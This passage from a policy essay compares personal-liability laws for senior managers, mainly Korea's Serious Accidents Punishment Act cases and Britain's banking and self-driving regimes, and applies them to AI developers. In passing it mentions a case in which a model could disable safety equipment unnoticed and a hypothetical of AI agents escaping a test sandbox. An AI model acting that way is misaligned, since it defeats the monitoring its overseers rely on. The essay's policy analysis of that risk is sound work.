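On 29 January 2022, two days after the Act took effect, a bank of earth collapsed and buried three workers at a quarry in Yangju run by Sampyo Industry. Prosecutors charged Jeong Do-won, the chairman of the company's business group, as the responsible manager, although Sampyo Industry had its own chief executive.

Prosecutors argued that Jeong had been involved in running the company. He attended regular briefings, received reports and sometimes gave instructions. They also alleged that he had condoned and ordered a dangerous method of digging, which cut away the foot of the slope to produce more stone. The court did not find enough evidence of this, and thought such decisions belonged to the site manager or the chief executive.

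On 10 February 2026, the Uijeongbu District Court acquitted Jeong. The law firm Shin & Kim's *대표이사가 아닌 계열사 총괄회장은 특수한 경우가 아닌 이상, 중대재해처벌법상 경영책임자에 해당하지 않는다는* (2026) sets out the test the court applied. The responsible manager is normally the chief executive. Someone else is the responsible manager instead only if they ran the business so directly that the chief executive could not perform the duty, or would have found it extremely difficult. Sampyo's chief executive had a dedicated safety department and a budget for it, and there was no evidence that Jeong had interfered to that extent.

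The judge also relied on "the size and organization of Sampyo Group" (Asia Business Daily's translation), which left her unsure that Jeong was in a position to carry out the Act's duties in any concrete way. The diffusion argument therefore succeeded, although the Act was meant to defeat it.

The court also acquitted the chief executive because it was not satisfied that he had ordered the unsafe work or known about it. Prosecutors had charged him with negligence and breaches of an older safety law but, according to Shin & Kim, not under the new Act. The court convicted four less senior people, including the head of safety at headquarters, and gave them suspended sentences. It acquitted Sampyo Industry under the new Act and fined it 100 million won under the older law.

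Nobody was convicted under the Act, partly because of how it is written. The company is liable only if its responsible manager committed the offence, so when the court decided that prosecutors had charged the wrong person, the case against the company failed too. A company can therefore avoid this part of the law if prosecutors misidentify the responsible manager, which is more likely when its hierarchy is complicated.

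It is less clear that prosecutors would have won by charging the chief executive under the Act, because he could have argued that two days was too little time to set up a new safety system.

The Federation of Korean Trade Unions warned that if courts read the responsibility of top decision-makers narrowly, it would become more likely that companies "will intentionally disperse or evade responsibility through their organizational structures". This warning is a prediction, and Sampyo's structure existed before the Act. But the ruling gives a controlling owner a reason to appoint a chief executive for each company, issue instructions orally and stay out of safety meetings.

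Prosecutors appealed, so the acquittal is not final. 이데일리's *'중처법 1호 사고' 정도원 삼표 회장, 2심 내달 시작…1심 무죄* (2026) reported on 7 November that the appeal would begin in December.

### Passing the duty to a safety chief

A chief executive can also try to pass the duty to a subordinate, but for the first few years this did not work. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a study of 53 lower-court rulings up to July 2025, found that courts treated the chief executive as the responsible manager and never treated a chief safety officer as the only one.

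That changed in December 2025, when a court in Yeoju acquitted a main contractor's chief executive on the ground that the chief safety officer was the responsible manager. Prosecutors had charged the chief executive after a subcontractor's employee died on a lifting platform at a warehouse construction site in Icheon. Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아* (2026) lists the facts that persuaded the judge. The contractor had moved all safety work into a new department. Its head sat on the board, had 30 years' experience in construction and had the final say on safety, while the chief executive had little experience of the industry.

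The Supreme Court dealt with delegation in October 2026, in a case about a fire that killed 23 people at the lithium battery maker Aricell. Its chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, denied that he was the responsible manager. His son, Park Joong-un, ran operations and was also the safety supervisor.

Aricell had clear warnings before the fire. Its batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, according to 최 (2026), in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*, and it had not carried out a risk assessment since 2023. Another battery exploded two days before the fire. Prosecutors found that Aricell still moved the others from the same production period to the workshop and stacked them there in bulk.

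The court looked at actual power and ignored job titles. The responsible manager is whoever really runs the business and has the final say over its organization, staff and budget. A safety chief can take on the duty only with comparable authority, including the final say over the staff and money for safety. If no safety chief has that authority, the chief executive bears the duty alone. Even when one does, the chief executive keeps the duty for any matter the safety chief cannot decide alone.

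Aricell had nobody who met that description, so the court upheld the father's conviction and four-year prison sentence. The son received seven years, mainly for negligence and other safety offences, and the company was fined 800 million won. A trial court had given both men 15 years, but the appeal court reduced these sentences after overturning some of the charges and taking account of settlements with the families (Jung, 2026, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*). Korea's two union federations thought the final sentence was far too light.

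This test works well against delegation that exists only on paper. OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on a release, so appointing a head of safety would not relieve the chief executive of the duty for that decision unless the head of safety could delay a release without anyone's permission.

The ruling also made it harder to rely on general written rules as a defence. Aricell had rules on risk assessment, but the court held that they did not amount to the procedure the Act required because they took no specific account of the danger of making batteries from lithium. A judge applying the same reasoning to the Leeds developer would ask whether its release process specifically dealt with the danger of a model that can disable safety equipment unnoticed.

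But a father and son ran Aricell, so the case was fairly easy. It does not show how the test would work in a group with dozens of companies. The Sampyo appeal may be the first chance to find out.

### Larger companies and the effect on deaths

Two other outcomes in 2026 suggest that large companies were absent early on at least partly because too little time had passed. In October 2022, a worker in her twenties died in a machine at a factory of SPL, which belongs to SPC, one of Korea's biggest bakery groups. In June 2026, an appeal court raised the company's fine from 100 million to two billion won and gave its former chief executive a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years, according to 서울신문's *노동자 끼임 사망, 현장 책임 무겁다”…1심 1억→2심 ‘역대 최고 20억’* (2026).

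A court of first instance had already fined a shipbuilder two billion won, although the newspaper called the later fine the highest ever. The court also sentenced the shipbuilder's chief executive to two years in prison without suspending the sentence, according to Shin & Kim's *조선소에서 하청업체 근로자가 선박 핸드레일 보수 작업을 준비하던 중 추락하여 사망한 사건과*.

Five workers have died at the steelmaker SeAH Besteel's Gunsan plant since the Act took effect. On 24 November 2026 a court gave the former chief executive and the former head of the plant the same sentence of two years, suspended for three (김, 2026, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*). The repeated deaths probably made it easier to convict the chief executive, because someone in that position who has seen several fatal accidents cannot plausibly blame the next one on a local lapse.

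It is uncertain whether the threat of punishment has saved lives. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reported that companies' safety budgets had grown faster than their research budgets, though more than 800 people a year were still dying in accidents at work. A narrower official count recorded 253 deaths in the first half of 2026, 11.8% fewer than a year earlier. This was the biggest fall since that count began in 2022. However, *상반기 산업재해 사망 253명…역대 최대 감소에도 대형 제조업서↑* (양, 2026) reported that deaths at large manufacturers rose.

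The research service found in 2025 that deaths had fallen significantly only in workplaces with five to 49 employees, most of which the Act did not cover until 2024. If fear of prison were the main cause, deaths should have fallen first in larger businesses.

Parliament has since added a penalty that does not depend on identifying the responsible manager. An amendment to the older safety law, passed in October 2026, lets the authorities take up to 5% of the operating profit of a company with repeated deaths, according to 최 (2026), in *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*.

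### Senior managers in British banks

Under the Senior Managers Regime, British banking regulators start with the company's breach and then look for the person responsible for that part of the business. The regime began in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The remedy for this organizational diffusion was to write down who was in charge of what.

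A bank must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map showing how those responsibilities fit together, so that someone is responsible for every important area. Regulators approve managers before they start the job. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for that area if he or she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The usual penalties are fines and bans from the industry.

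Parliament originally went further and required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take them.

Regulators have rarely used these powers. In the regime's first seven years, they seem to have fined only two senior bank managers for breaking its rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Because the misconduct was Staley's own, it would have been easy to attribute to him without a map of managers' responsibilities.

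The other case is a much better test. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many people out. TSB had given the work to an IT company in the same banking group, which relied on dozens of subcontractors. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

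Abarca was the senior manager responsible for the bank's IT outsourcing, and he had relied on the IT company's assurance that its subcontractors were ready without doing enough to check it. He had not written the faulty software or chosen every supplier, but the long supply chain was no defence because managing it was his job. An AI developer's head of infrastructure could be in a very similar position if a contractor's sandbox had a security hole.

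TSB's fine was almost 600 times Abarca's, and regulators announced no penalty against anyone above him. The case is therefore evidence that the regime can find a responsible person, but weaker evidence that it will find the person who set the deadline.

Supporters say the regime works mostly by changing behaviour before anything goes wrong. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on how individuals behaved, though firms had an obvious incentive to give their own regulator favourable answers. In July 2025 the government proposed to roughly halve the regime's administrative burden, mainly by simplifying approvals and paperwork, while keeping its basic structure.

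### The person who vouches for a self-driving car

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company that answers for how a self-driving vehicle drives may similarly have to choose a "nominated individual" to be responsible for the information it gives the government. The company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds what it should have provided. The nominated individual can be guilty too, unless they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the offence.

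This duty is much narrower than the Korean one. The nominated individual answers only for whether the government received an honest account of the vehicle's safety, not for every crash. This makes the duty easier to define and perform. It also directly addresses the problem of scattered knowledge, because one person has to collect what the engineers know before signing.

In the Leeds case, a duty like this would have made someone responsible for getting the evaluator's full result and the engineer's list to a regulator, but it would have worked only if the law required the developer to report such information. Nobody yet knows how well the British rule will work, because the government does not expect the full scheme for self-driving vehicles to operate until the second half of 2027.

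### Named duties at AI developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a responsibility map for AI developers. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to defining who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the organization.

The code separates four jobs. A board committee or an independent body oversees the company's handling of risk. Executives who run research or products manage the risks those activities create. Another executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors that risk management. An auditor or similar person checks that the system works. Companies also have to give these people enough authority, staff and money.

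Separating the second and third jobs is sensible, since an executive under pressure to launch a model is badly placed to judge whether the launch is safe. But the code does not create a named-person duty, because nobody answers personally for a breach and the AI Act's fines fall on the company. Developers may also be tempted to keep responsibilities vague, because a clear allocation could help prosecutors.

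Proposals to impose duties on individuals have been modest so far. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a developer's annual statement of compliance. An earlier version would have treated a false statement as perjury, but legislators removed that provision after the industry objected.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's demands for information. If the company commits an offence by failing to comply, the manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Such a rule might have helped California in its dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas.

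At AI developers, naming a responsible person would probably be most valuable for dangerous tests, because OpenAI's framework is much less clear about who approves those than about who approves releases. A law could require a developer to register one person for each such test, who would have the power to stop it and a duty to check the sandbox, the monitoring and any earlier alerts. If agents then escaped the sandbox, investigators would know whom to question first.

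Such laws would also help when AI agents do the work. A person with a duty to supervise a test could not argue that no employee had chosen what the agents did, because the duty would be to arrange monitoring that a human could act on. The laws would also help in disputes about who overruled whom. Florida would have less need to prove that Sam Altman personally cut the testing of GPT-4o if the law had already made him responsible for allowing enough time for it.

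To avoid Korea's mistake, the law would need to make an AI developer liable whether or not its registered person is convicted. Otherwise, a good excuse for one employee would also protect the whole company. Under the banking regime, regulators can penalize a bank even if they don't find a manager at fault.

### Scapegoats and reluctant candidates

Critics of named-person duties fear that companies will appoint someone to take the blame. The Korean cases lend this fear some support. In November 2026, a court acquitted an air cargo handler's chief executive of charges under the Act over the death of a man repairing a towing tractor, but convicted the safety manager and a team leader of other offences, according to 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026). The Sampyo case ended similarly.

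However, those less senior employees were convicted of negligence or breaches of ordinary safety law, and prosecutors could have charged them without the new Act. The Act failed to reach anyone higher up. A greater concern is that someone with the title but no power will be made a scapegoat. The Aricell test protects that person by tying the duty to control of staff and money, and the British regime does so by holding people only to what someone in their position could reasonably have done. Both depend on courts and regulators looking closely at how the company really works, which takes time.

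Delegation to a safety chief is harder to judge because it can be what the public should want. An experienced safety chief with a budget and a seat on the board may prevent more deaths than a chief executive who knows little about the subject. The Yeoju ruling rewards companies for making that appointment properly. But delegation becomes a way to evade responsibility if the chief executive still controls what makes the work dangerous, such as the pace of construction or a model's release date. A safety chief who cannot change the release date should not carry the chief executive's duty to allow enough time for testing.

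Personal liability may also deter good candidates. AI developers need safety leaders with rare skills, and several left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. A careful person might refuse a job in which they could go to prison for someone else's mistake, and the job might then go to someone less careful. Those who accept may spend their time building a record to defend themselves.

There seems to be little evidence on how often this happens. Only three of the 85 Korean managers with final sentences went to prison, and British regulators have fined few managers, so the risk to a conscientious manager is smaller than the penalties in these laws suggest. A duty to take reasonable steps could even make the job more attractive to a serious candidate, who could tell the chief executive that the law required more staff or another month of testing. This is much less likely if the duty carries a minimum prison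 term and the law doesn't make clear what counts as enough.
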